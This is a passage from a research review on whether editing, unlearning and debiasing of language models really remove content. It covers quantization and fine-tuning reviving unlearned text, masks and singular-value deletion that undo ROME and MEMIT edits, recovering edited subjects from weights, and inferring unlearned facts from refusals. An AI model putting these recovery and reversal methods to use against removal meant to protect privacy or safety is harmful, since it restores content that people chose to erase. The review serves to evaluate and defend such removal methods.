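| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

How far edits fade depends heavily on the model and the kind of fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's losses are large on Llama 2 because later training can overwrite the little-used directions that hold its edits without making the model worse at its new task. Storing edits in these directions keeps them from damaging other facts, but may also make the edits easier to erase.

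When an edit fades, the old answer may return, but sometimes a third answer appears. A model edited to connect an Indian television programme with Poland went back to "India". Another model, edited to say that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris, said "London" after fine-tuning. A third model, which had originally given the wrong family for a group of lichens, repeated the name in the question instead of giving either its original answer or the edited one. Cheng and colleagues report that models often fall back on a common word of a similar kind. They base this on reading examples, so they give no rate.

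Their results on CounterFact give some indication of how often this happens. That dataset counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more likely than the old one. For Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the new answer was more likely in 99.1% of cases before fine-tuning and 52.4% after LoRA. In nearly half the cases after LoRA, the old answer was therefore at least as likely as the new one. It may not have been the answer the model actually gave, since a third answer could be more likely than both, as "London" was. For GPT-J with the same edits, fine-tuning changed almost nothing.

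LoRA does not change the edited weights, so an edit that fades during LoRA fine-tuning is still stored there. The added matrices suppress it, much as the edit suppressed the fact it replaced. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers also weakened edits. In one comparison with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, it reduced edit success from 100% to 60.3%, while fine-tuning only the edited layers reduced it to 57.8%. Fine-tuning all layers reduced it only to 90.6%, perhaps because each layer then had to change less.

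Fine-tuning changed the models' activations much more than editing had, and in a direction nearly perpendicular to the edit's change. In the small networks, by contrast, the weights moved back along the line of the removal. The two studies measured different things, but a perpendicular change would help explain why a model whose edit has faded can answer "London" as well as "Paris".

Fine-tuning can even make a failed edit succeed. One model was edited to give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. After the edit it answered "United States", but after fine-tuning it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues suggest that other edits in the same batch had been suppressing "English", and that fine-tuning weakened those edits.

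### How rounding can cancel a change

Companies often quantize a model to save memory. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a fixed grid, and this rounding may erase a small change to a weight. For example, if removing a belief changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, a grid with a step of 0.1 rounds both values to 0.5.

| Weight after editing or unlearning | Rounded value | Rounded value of the original | Result |
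|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The change vanishes |
| 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.5 | The change survives |

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) state the general condition in *Forgetting Only What Matters*: rounding with a step of Δ cancels a weight's change from w to w′ exactly when w/Δ and w′/Δ round to the same whole number.

In a common scheme, the step for N bits is the largest weight in a group divided by 2^(N−1). The step is 1/8 of the largest weight at 4 bits and 1/128 at 8 bits, so the 8-bit grid is sixteen times as fine. If the step is 0.1 at 4 bits, it is 0.00625 at 8 bits. The weights 0.52 and 0.54 then round to 0.51875 and 0.5375, which preserves most of the change.

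Even rounding weights to 4 bits does not completely erase a small change spread over many of them. If the possible values are 0.1 apart and the original weights are spread evenly between them, raising each weight by 0.02 before rounding makes about one in five round to the next value, 0.1 higher. The average change is still 0.02, but it now comes from larger jumps in the weights that were near a rounding boundary. Experiments are needed to show whether the model still behaves as if it had forgotten something.

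### Unlearned models at 8 and 4 bits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, used gradient ascent and NPO to unlearn news articles and the Harry Potter novels. When they combined these methods with training to protect other abilities, the full-precision models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and the 4-bit versions retained 83%. Quantizing to 8 bits changed little.

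In one experiment, researchers gave models the openings of passages from the Harry Potter books and scored how closely the continuations matched the real text, with 100 as a perfect match. The original model scored 99.8. A version of gradient ascent reduced this to 13.0, slightly below the 14.3 of a reference model retrained without the books, so by this measure the unlearning looked complete. After quantization to 4 bits, however, the unlearned model scored 75.6, while the reference model scored only 13.6. Since quantization did not raise the reference model's score, the text must still have been in the unlearned model.

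Zhang and colleagues blame the small weight changes that engineers use to avoid harming the rest of the model. Their remedy makes larger changes, but only to the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten text. With one form of NPO, this reduced the 4-bit score on the passages from 66.0 to 0. The model's score on related knowledge it was supposed to keep also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2.

More recent methods vary widely. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) repeated the test on the Harry Potter books. Its method, MASC, lowers the score of a forgotten word only until it is no longer clearly higher than the scores of the model's other likely words. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO. The table shows how closely each model reproduced passages and how well it answered questions about the books. Lower scores mean less remains.

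| Model | Passages, full precision | Passages, 4 bits | Questions, full precision | Questions, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 | 94.0 | 47.1 | 38.1 |
| Retrained reference | 14.5 | 14.0 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| SimNPO | 0 | 71.3 | 0 | 34.0 |
| NPO with protection of other abilities | 0 | 49.2 | 23.3 | 36.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29.0 |
| RMU | 11.1 | 8.4 | 22.4 | 11.2 |
| MASC | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30.9 | 25.5 |

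SimNPO seemed to work perfectly at full precision but was among the worst methods at 4 bits. Its initial score of 0 on the questions was already suspicious, because a model that had never been trained on the books scored 30.3. Gradient difference passed on the passages but not on the questions, so a tester who checked only for copied text would have missed that the content had returned.

RMU and MASC held up on both measures. On news articles, MASC's scores rose at 4 bits from 1.1 to 5.8 for passages and from 19.4 to 28.8 for questions, but stayed below those of the retrained reference. RMU's success here is weak evidence of erasure, since Deeb and Roger used retraining to recover most of what RMU had removed. Rounding may simply leave RMU's disturbance of the activations in place.

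8-bit precision is not always safe either. Ranjan and colleagues used seven methods to unlearn facts from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and with every method the model reproduced more of the forgotten text at 8 bits than at full precision. With LUNAR, which steers the model's activations towards a refusal, the score for reproduced text rose from 12.8 at full precision to 31.4 at 8 bits and 38.8 at 4 bits. The original model scored 58. With the researchers' own method, which concentrates its changes in a few layers, the score rose from 12.4 to 20.4 at 8 bits and 24.4 at 4 bits. The 4-bit score is about twice the full-precision score, but still well below the original model's.

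*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an unlearned model's preferences between right and wrong answers differ from those of a retrained reference. The score is a p-value, so a value near zero means that the two models clearly differ. The paper's own method, which picks a separate layer for each input, averaged 0.89 at full precision, 0.92 at 8 bits and 0.30 at 4 bits. The researchers interpret the 4-bit result as a decline in robustness and suggest that the method's change is too narrow to survive coarse rounding. But a p-value of 0.30 would not normally count as evidence of a difference, and RMU's average rose from 0.14 to 0.35 from full precision to 4 bits. The test can detect that a quantized model no longer resembles the reference, but it does not measure how much of the removed content has come back.

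Quantization can also undo changes to behaviour. The company Perplexity trained a model to drop censorship, but the model became censored again when it was quantized. A test at full precision is therefore weak evidence of how a quantized version will behave, so that version needs its own test before release.

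## Where does the old content survive, and what marks does removal leave?

A model edited with ROME or MEMIT usually still contains enough information to produce the old answer. Researchers have recovered old answers by deleting part of the edited matrix, in one case without using any information about the original fact. The evidence from inside unlearned networks is weaker because the main restoration studies used image classifiers and toy networks. Removal can also leave marks that may reveal what someone edited or unlearned, even if the content is gone.

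### Why don't later layers undo an edit?

McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they disabled a layer of a language model, later layers increased their own contributions and restored some of the original output. This makes removal harder to check. If a tester switches off a component and the answer stays the same, that component may still have held the fact, because other components may have compensated for its loss.

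Self-repair should also bring the old answer back after an edit to a single layer. For this reason, Holmov and colleagues propose that ROME and MEMIT only suppress the old answer. On their account, the edit writes such a strong signal for the new answer that later attention heads pass on little else. If this is right, edits to very different facts should depend on some of the same weights, and removing those weights should bring the old facts back.

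### One mask for thousands of edits

To test this, Holmov and colleagues trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps a weight where the mask has a 1 and sets it to zero where the mask has a 0. For ROME, the researchers made 3,000 separate edits, each with its own edited matrix, and trained one mask to work on all of them. The loss, slightly simplified, has three terms:

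L = β × KL + max(0, s − 0.1) + max(0, 3 − log(p_old / p_new))

Training changes only the mask. KL measures how far the masked model's output is from the original model's. The mask removes a share s of the weights, and the middle term penalizes removing more than a tenth. The last term stays positive until the old answer is about 20 times as likely as the new one.

The researchers then applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on. For MEMIT, they trained a mask for one of the edited layers on a batch of 1,000 edits and tested it on another 1,000.

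| Model and method | Weights removed from the layer | Old answer more likely than new | Top word matches the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), ROME | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), ROME | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), MEMIT | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), MEMIT | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

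Without the mask, the old answer was more likely than the new one in at most 7.2% of cases, and usually in fewer than 2%.

The last column is better evidence because the other measure shows only whether the old answer is more likely than the new one, and both can be unlikely. The original GPT-2 XL gave the true answers in this dataset an average probability of only 4.5%.

A fixed pattern of zeros can hardly contain the answers to all these new questions. But it might favour common answers, since the training and test facts came from the same ten relations and probably shared many answers. When the researchers tried the ROME masks on ten other relations, the old answer was more likely than the new one in 77% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59% for Llama. Favouring common answers is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result, at least in GPT-2 XL.

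In GPT-2 XL, only 18% of the weights the mask removed were among those that ROME had changed most. The mask deletes each weight entirely, including the part set by pretraining, so it disables the edit without restoring the original weights. The side effects were mostly modest. Perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text, rose from 17.8 to 44.5 after ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and fell to 25.7 with the mask. For Llama with MEMIT, it rose from 9.5 to 10.8 after editing and to 12.5 with the mask.

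### What happens in the later layers

Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to estimate how much each layer adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP contributed about 35 times as much after a ROME edit as before, and the contributions of later attention layers rose sharply. In Llama, attention contributions rose mainly around layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these peaks but barely changed most of the MLPs' contributions. The researchers conclude that edits work by drawing excess attention to the edited signal, while the MLPs still encode the original fact. This would fit the success of MEMENTO, whose prefix weakens the edit's signal at the subject's name.

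The measurements do not establish that the heads attend more to anything, because a head that attends to the subject's name exactly as before will still pass on a stronger signal if the vector there contains one. The evidence from Llama is also weak, because the edited answer hardly dominated the output there. Its average probability was only about 0.0002, compared with 0.87 in GPT-2 XL.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* separately checks this in GPT-2 XL and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. It divides the log-probability of each answer into contributions from the attention and MLP layers, then compares these before and after successful edits. It also finds that attention in the middle and late layers does most to promote the new answer. But it finds that attention and MLPs together suppress the old answer in the middle layers, whereas Holmov and colleagues found that the later MLPs worked much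 as they had before the edit.

Both findings are compatible with suppression. *The Anatomy of an Edit* found a similar pattern for four editing methods, including one that only adds examples to the prompt and changes no weights. The old fact must still be in the weights after that kind of edit, so a drop in the MLPs' support for an answer does not show that their weights have lost it.

Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask active while ROME was making its edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this to mean that edits need the masked weights. But ROME chooses its weight change so that the edited key retrieves exactly the new value, so a mask that cancels part of the change makes the key retrieve a different value. Repeating the test with a random mask of the same size would show how much of the fall this accounts for. They tested blocking only on ROME, and the whole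 study covers just ROME and MEMIT on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so other methods may work differently.

### Undoing an edit without the original weights

Training the mask required the original model and the old answers to thousands of questions. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes a way to undo edits that needs only the edited weights. It relies on the fact that any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row:

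W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The vectors u and v have length 1, and the singular values σ give the size of each piece, largest first. ROME's rank-one change has the same form as each piece and is unusually large, so it should make up much of the first few pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the first piece pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's change (cosine similarity 0.98). In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the similarity was only 0.20 because the edit was spread over several pieces.

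The researchers deleted the first few pieces and asked the question again. They did this for 310 edits, each made separately, and counted an edit as reversed when the model's next token matched the original model's.

| Model | Original answer after deleting one piece | Best result | Edited answer remaining at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (11 pieces) | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (14 pieces) | 2.3% |
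| Llama 3 (8B) | 5.5% | 80.0% (15 pieces) | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 31.9% | 62.9% (13 pieces) | 26.1% |

The best results are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the number of pieces using the same facts they tested on. But the scores changed little beyond about ten pieces. Reversal did not reduce Llama's performance on six standard language tasks.

This is strong evidence of suppression, because the researchers added nothing to the edited model, but it doesn't show that the edited layer still holds everything it held before. In the worked example, the edit left the matrix with the columns v*, 0.333v and 0.734v. If v* is at right angles to v and at least as long, the largest piece is exactly the column v*, and deleting it has the same effect as zeroing the first neuron. k₃ still fetches 70% of the old value, but k₁, the key used in the edit, fetches nothing.

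The edit destroyed the old value at k₁, at least in that layer. If a real model returns to its original answer after such a deletion, the answer must come from other layers, or from parts of the key that the edit did not overwrite. An edit can therefore erase part of what one layer stored without removing the fact from the model.

Deleting the largest pieces undoes every edit in the matrix, including those the engineer wants to keep. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made 100 edits to a model, then tried to reverse 50 of them. Their method learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each number in the leading vectors u and v. The user must specify which facts to reverse, but the method needs neither the original weights nor the old answers. It uses the output of the model with all the edits reversed as its target.

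The table shows results for edits from the CounterFact dataset. The middle columns give the share of chosen facts on which the model's output matched the original model's, and the last column gives the share of the other facts on which it still matched the edited model's.

| Model and method | Chosen facts, before reversal | Chosen facts, after reversal | Other edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 21% | 96% | 74% |
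| Mistral 7B, ROME | 31% | 84% | 90% |
| Llama 3 (8B), ROME | 28% | 76% | 84% |
| Llama 3 (8B), MEMIT | 21% | 59% | 55% |
| Llama 3 (8B), AlphaEdit | 26% | 50% | 57% |

Edits to the same matrix are evidently separate enough to undo individually, at least when there are only 100. Jiang and colleagues suggest that MEMIT and AlphaEdit are harder to reverse because they spread each edit over several layers. The lower scores for these methods may only mean that the reversal failed to isolate the edit, so the scores aren't evidence that the methods erase more. For comparison, the researchers also used AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back. On CounterFact, this reversed about as many facts as the reversal method and usually kept more of the other edits, but on zsRE it usually kept fewer.

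### Putting features back into an unlearned network

Unlearning by further training changes many weights and leaves no single large piece to delete. Two 2026 studies instead tried to restore a removed feature inside the network.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, worked with image classifiers. They applied twelve unlearning methods to make a vision transformer forget one class of image, either birds or petrol pumps. A sparse autoencoder identified the features most specific to that class. The researchers then ran each image through both the original and the unlearned model, and replaced the unlearned model's value for each of these features with

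ĥ = h_unlearned + 10 × (h_original − h_unlearned)

For eight of the twelve methods, this raised accuracy on the forgotten class above 80% in at least one of the three layers tested. The researchers conclude that most methods only suppress the class.

The test cannot fully support that conclusion, because it copies information from the original model and amplifies the difference tenfold. A high score shows that the later layers still turn bird features into the answer "bird", but the unlearned model may no longer be able to produce those features itself.

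One of the twelve methods took a model pretrained on a large general collection and retrained it on images that excluded the forgotten class. Even this model's accuracy on birds rose from 0% to as much as 99.6%. Jang and colleagues attribute the rise to features left over from pretraining, which is plausible. But the retrained model had presumably never learned to attach the label "bird" to anything, so the amplified features may be able to produce the label without any stored link between them. If a test also recovers the class in a model retrained without it, a high score is weak evidence that unlearning failed.

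Only EU-K, a method that resets some of the layers, stayed at 0% in every test. The model's later layers no longer turn the original features into the forgotten label, but its earlier layers may still produce some of those features.

*Hidden not Deleted* includes a necessary control, using toy networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. In 100 of the networks, two features, A and B, point in opposite directions along one line. The researchers trained the output stage to stop reporting B, then restored B's saved constant. The score is how often a network gives a higher B output to an input that contains B than to one that doesn't, where 0.5 is guessing. It rose from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold with about 1% false alarms, the networks detected B in about 36% of the inputs that contained it.

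Taking the absolute value of the suppressed score also made the B output larger. But the output rose most when the input contained only A, and the detection score was 0.159, far worse than guessing. A tester who tried only inputs containing B would have mistaken this for recovery. The corresponding check for the image classifiers would test whether the same intervention makes the model call other objects birds.

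When the researchers let the input encoder change at the same rate as the rest of the model, instead of freezing it, restoring the constant gave a score of only 0.501. A linear probe's score on the internal state fell from 0.867 to 0.511, but a more flexible classifier based on decision trees still scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise to the internal state reduced the classifier's score to about 0.5, so the remaining trace was faint. A linear probe that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the content is gone.

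Training on the other outputs was enough to weaken B. The researchers took the networks with suppressed outputs and trained them only to reconstruct the other 15 features. When B still appeared in the inputs, the size of its contribution to the internal state fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they set B to zero in the inputs, its contribution stayed at 0.2. B did not help predict the other features, so its contribution only disturbed them. Under simplifying assumptions, the extra error is

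(σ² / n) × vᵀHv

Here σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs, v is B's contribution, and H measures how strongly the other outputs pick it up. Training can reduce this error by shrinking v.

Training on a retain set might therefore gradually erase unwanted content that appears in the retained text but doesn't help predict it. The researchers do not claim that language models behave this way, and facts in real text are rarely as independent as the features in these networks.

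### Marks in the weights

A person who has never seen a model's original weights can still detect that someone has edited them. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* finds that deleting the largest pieces of a matrix changes the model's output on unrelated text more if the matrix contains an edit. The researchers deleted from 0 to 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave to each of 100 Wikipedia passages. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, which gave 1.84 and 1.36.

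The researchers also trained models to identify the implanted answer from the edited matrix alone. For ROME edits, accuracy was 91% to 99% for kinds of facts covered in training and 87% to 99.7% for other kinds. Training used 600 edited versions of the matrix, so anyone using this method must first be able to produce such examples. The method recovers the implanted answer, not the original, so it is mainly useful for detecting planted falsehoods.

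A person with the weights from before and after an edit can learn more. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, assume this person also knows the editing method and its settings, and has lists of possible subjects and question wordings that include the right ones. In tests on three models, with 10 to 100 facts edited at once by MEMIT or AlphaEdit, they identified between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects on average. The weight change reveals the subjects because both methods compute it from the subjects' keys. For 100 edits to Llama 3, they identified 99% of the subjects from the weights, but only between 43% and 69% when they had access only to the two versions' output probabilities.

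For 100 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, Sun and colleagues recovered the original answer within 20 guesses in 74% to 81% of cases. The recovered answer came from the unedited model, so the result does not show that the edited model still contains it. A company that publishes an edited model after releasing the original may therefore direct people to the information it wanted to hide.

Sun and colleagues propose a defence that mixes the keys of unrelated decoy subjects into the weight change. At a moderate strength, it moved the true subjects' average rank on the candidate list from 51 to 394, while MEMIT's efficacy stayed at about 95%. Stronger settings damaged the edits, especially with AlphaEdit.

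### Marks in refusals

A model's refusals can also reveal what it has unlearned. Au and colleagues showed this using only text queries and known prompts that the model should still answer. Their method assumes that these prompts also mention the forgotten subjects. In the main tests, each model had unlearned private facts about one subject or one pair of subjects.

Even on the worst of the three datasets, the researchers recovered an average of 86% of the forgotten prompts. Between 32% and 42% of the prompts the researchers listed were false alarms, because the models also refused some questions they had not been trained to forget. The search took between 500 and 5,000 queries per model.

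Ordinary forgetting scores did not detect this. After NPO on one dataset, the models' responses had no words in common with the forgotten answers, yet Au and colleagues recovered 96% of the forgotten prompts. Of the three methods tested, LUNAR had the lowest recovery rate, which still averaged 78%.

A model could lose an answer and still refuse the question, so a recognizable refusal does not show that the answer remains in the weights. But such a refusal can be harmful. Au and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant that has unlearned a link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it answers other questions about the patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal discloses the link. A reference model retrained without the link would not be expected to single out that question.

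## Do removed social biases come back?

Debiased models often still show a bias when testers compare two texts side by side, ask an ambiguous question or continue the conversation for several turns. In many of these cases the bias had probably never left the model, because the debiasing covered only one kind of test. Reducing one bias can also increase another. It is less clear whether further training or compression can bring back a removed bias, as they can with removed facts.

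### Why a bias is harder to remove than a fact

An engineer can write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, then edit how the model processes the subject's name. A gender bias can't be targeted this way because it is a tendency across many answers. If a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she", the answer isn't wrong, since many nurses are women.

A bias comes from so many sentences in the training data that it would be very hard to train a model without them for comparison. Researchers usually compare a debiased model with an ideal instead, such as a model that prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite exactly half the time.

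Biases also overlap with true knowledge. "Woman" goes with "she" by definition, while "nurse" goes with "she" only by stereotype. A debiased model should keep the first link and lose the second. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) examined whether models handle definitions and stereotypes separately. They wrote prompts for each, such as "The sister identifies as" and "The nurse identifies as". For each kind of prompt, they looked for a circuit, meaning the smallest set of connections inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that reproduced at least 80% of its behaviour on those prompts. The stereotype circuit also fully reproduced the model's behaviour on prompts such as "She identifies as", where the pronoun settles the answer.

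Some of this overlap may come from the answers rather than the stereotypes. The answer to both kinds of prompt is "female" or "male", so the model must use whatever components produce those words in both cases. Circuits for predicting these words worked slightly better on other prompts with the same kind of answer (77.2% of the behaviour on average) than on prompts that called for a pronoun (72.9%).

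Veloso and Schütze then zeroed the activations of the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers. This has the same effect on the output as zeroing those neurons' columns of weights. The table shows how the Llama model divided its probability among three candidate answers.

| Answer | Stereotype prompts, before | Stereotype prompts, after | Factual prompts, before | Factual prompts, after |
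|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 67.7% | 47.0% | 91.5% | 79.9% |
| Opposite gender | 28.9% | 23.8% | 7.2% | 12.4% |
| Neutral word | 3.4% | 29.2% | 1.3% | 7.8% |

On the stereotype prompts, the lost probability went to neutral words such as "they" and "person", which is the desired result. But the model also assigned a lower probability to a sister being female. A test that covered only stereotypes would have missed this damage. DAMA, which removes directions from MLP layers, caused similar damage to factual gender associations.

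### What projection guarantees

Early debiasing methods projected a gender direction out of word embeddings. In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that this hid much of the bias without removing it. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) summarizes their finding that the projection onto the gender direction was gone, but words with the same stereotype still clustered together. For example, "nurse" might no longer lean towards "she" but still lie close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer", so anyone with the debiased vectors could still sort the jobs by stereotype.

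Later methods remove more than one direction or choose the direction more carefully. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this with new classifiers until they do no better than guessing. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs only one calculation, which makes the average vector the same for both genders while changing the vectors as little as possible. Any linear score then has the same average for both genders, so under the usual training losses a linear classifier can do no better than making the same prediction for every vector.

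This guarantee does not cover other ways of reading the vectors. Suppose one number in the vector is equally often 1 and −1 for jobs stereotyped as female, and 0 for all other jobs. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe learns nothing from it. But the number's absolute value, which an MLP can easily compute, separates the groups perfectly. The guarantee also covers only the layer where the engineer applies the projection.

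It also doesn't cover what the model writes. In *BIASEDIT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested INLP on StereoSet, a benchmark that gives three versions of a sentence. One is a stereotype, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", another replaces "soft" with "determined" to reverse the stereotype, and the third uses "fish" and is meaningless. The stereotype score is the share of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version than to its opposite, ideally 50%. With INLP, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's gender score fell only from 72.3% to 68.2%, and its race and religion scores rose slightly. A small Gemma model's gender score fell to 52.2%, but the model also became much worse at telling meaningful sentences from meaningless ones.

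### Editing towards a score of 50%

INLP in these tests adjusts the model's vectors while it runs, whereas BiasEdit, which Xu and colleagues introduced, changes the model's weights. A small editor network takes the gradients for a batch of sentence pairs and produces a change to the MLP weights in one to three of the last layers. The researchers train the editor to make the stereotyped sentence and its opposite equally likely without changing the probability of the meaningless sentence.

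The table shows the stereotype scores before and after editing. The last column gives the range, over the three biases, of the fall in the language score. The language score is the share of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

| Model | Gender | Race | Religion | Fall in language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6% → 49.4% | 61.6% → 56.3% | 62.6% → 53.6% | 1.9 to 8.8 points |
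| Gemma (2B) | 69.3% → 48.6% | 64.2% → 55.9% | 62.4% → 47.4% | 4.4 to 5.4 points |
| Mistral (7B) | 70.2% → 46.2% | 65.0% → 51.5% | 56.1% → 50.4% | 0 to 8.8 points |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 72.3% → 49.2% | 65.0% → 53.5% | 60.9% → 51.1% | 10.0 to 13.4 points |

After the gender edits, the Llama model preferred the meaningless sentence in 17.6% of comparisons, up from 4.2%, although Xu and colleagues describe the effect on language ability as small.

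A score near 50% also doesn't show that the bias is gone. BiasEdit computes each weight change from the same sentences that the researchers then use to score it, so the result resembles the efficacy score for an edited fact. Xu and colleagues report that the edits also work for synonyms and gender-swapped sentences. But an edit to the last few layers can make two sentences equally likely by offsetting the stereotype while earlier layers still encode it.

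BiasEdit has been less reliable when other researchers tested it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, ran it on the same Llama model with the official code. The overall stereotype score fell from 67.7% to 45.2%, below the neutral 50%, so the model now leaned towards anti-stereotypes. Its language score fell by 26 points. Chand and colleagues adapted BiasEdit to a harder part of StereoSet, in which a separate second sentence carries the stereotype ("My neighbor is Hispanic", then "He doesn't speak English"). BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of runs on ten models. This was the best result of the four methods they compared, but BiasEdit's results also varied the most, and they counted any reduction as a success, even if the score fell well below 50%.

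### Removing bias neurons

If a stereotype depended on a few neurons, an engineer could remove it by zeroing them. In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in four versions of BERT, an older kind of model that fills gaps in a text. They collected 1,018 stereotypes, wrote ten prompts for each with the name of the group left blank, and measured how much each neuron contributed to filling the blank. They found an average of one to three neurons per stereotype.

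They then set these neurons' activations to zero while the models ran, without changing the weights. The models became less confident in the stereotyped answers, but also in their answers to control prompts. In one version, the paper's ratio for the increase in perplexity was 2.34 on the targeted stereotypes and 2.03 on the controls. The controls were stereotypes from other categories, so this comparison doesn't show whether the models got worse at ordinary language. Lower confidence in a stereotype also doesn't mean the models give fairer answers.

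Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, did change the weights. They gave models pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "Christian" and "Muslim" in a sentence about a job applicant, and ranked neurons by how much their responses differed within each pair. They then set all the weights of the top-ranked neurons to zero and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. BBQ has clear questions, which the text gives enough information to answer, and ambiguous ones, where it doesn't and the correct choice is "unknown". A positive bias score means the model leans towards stereotypes, and a negative score means it leans against them.

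The table shows the bias scores for religion in two Llama 3.2 models after the researchers zeroed neurons that responded to religion.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| 1B | 1 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 1B | 5 | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| 1B | 40 | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| 3B | None | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| 3B | 5 | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| 3B | 20 | 1.5% | −1.7% |

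In the smaller model, one neuron responded to religion more strongly than any other, with a score 32% above the next highest. Zeroing it barely changed the model's bias. The bias score for ambiguous questions across all of BBQ went from 1.70% to 1.82%, and five of nine sample texts were unchanged. Martra and colleagues conclude that such neurons regulate how a bias is expressed but do not store it, and that the rest of the network compensates when one is missing.

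The result is good evidence that this neuron does not hold the bias by itself, but weaker evidence about what the neuron does, because the ranking measures only how strongly a neuron responds. A neuron can respond strongly to the word "Muslim" while making the stereotyped answer less likely, or without affecting the answer at all. Voria and colleagues instead selected neurons that made the stereotyped answer more likely, which may be why suppressing them had a more consistent effect.

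A mixture of neurons that push in opposite directions would also explain why zeroing five neurons partly reduced the bias but zeroing 40 increased it. Zeroing also had mixed effects on the sample texts. In the smaller model's continuation of a story about a Black man and a police officer, zeroing five neurons that responded to race made the officer threaten to search the man instead of shooting him. But in a story about a Latino family, the same change made the neighbours start to hate the family. General ability hardly changed, with an average of 99.5% retained across the tests.

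Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, also took direction into account and obtained larger reductions in newer models. They looked for neurons that widened the gap between a more biased answer and a less biased one, then set those neurons' activations to zero at run time. On ambiguous BBQ questions in English, Chinese, German and Filipino, the bias score fell from 0.47 to 0.07 in Llama 3.1, from 0.60 to 0.47 in Gemma 3, and from 0.39 to 0.29 in Olmo 3. Accuracy on general knowledge tests fell by 10.3 percentage points in Llama 3.1, 4.4 in Gemma 3, and 1.5 in Olmo 3.

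The Llama result is less impressive than it looks. The bias score is

s = (1 − accuracy) × (2b − 1)

where b is the share of biased answers among those other than "unknown". A model that picks answers at random has b = 0.5 and therefore scores 0, the same as a perfectly fair model. Llama lost the most general knowledge as well as the most bias, so some of the improvement may be a side effect of damage.

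Gamboa and colleagues also listed the 500 most important bias neurons for each language. Any two languages shared only 6.6% to 30.6% of them, with the least overlap between Chinese and Filipino in Olmo. Removing only the neurons found with English prompts would therefore leave most of the Filipino ones in place. The researchers did not test whether the bias in Filipino would remain, but the low overlap makes it risky to assume that debiasing in English also works in other languages.

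### When reducing one bias changes another

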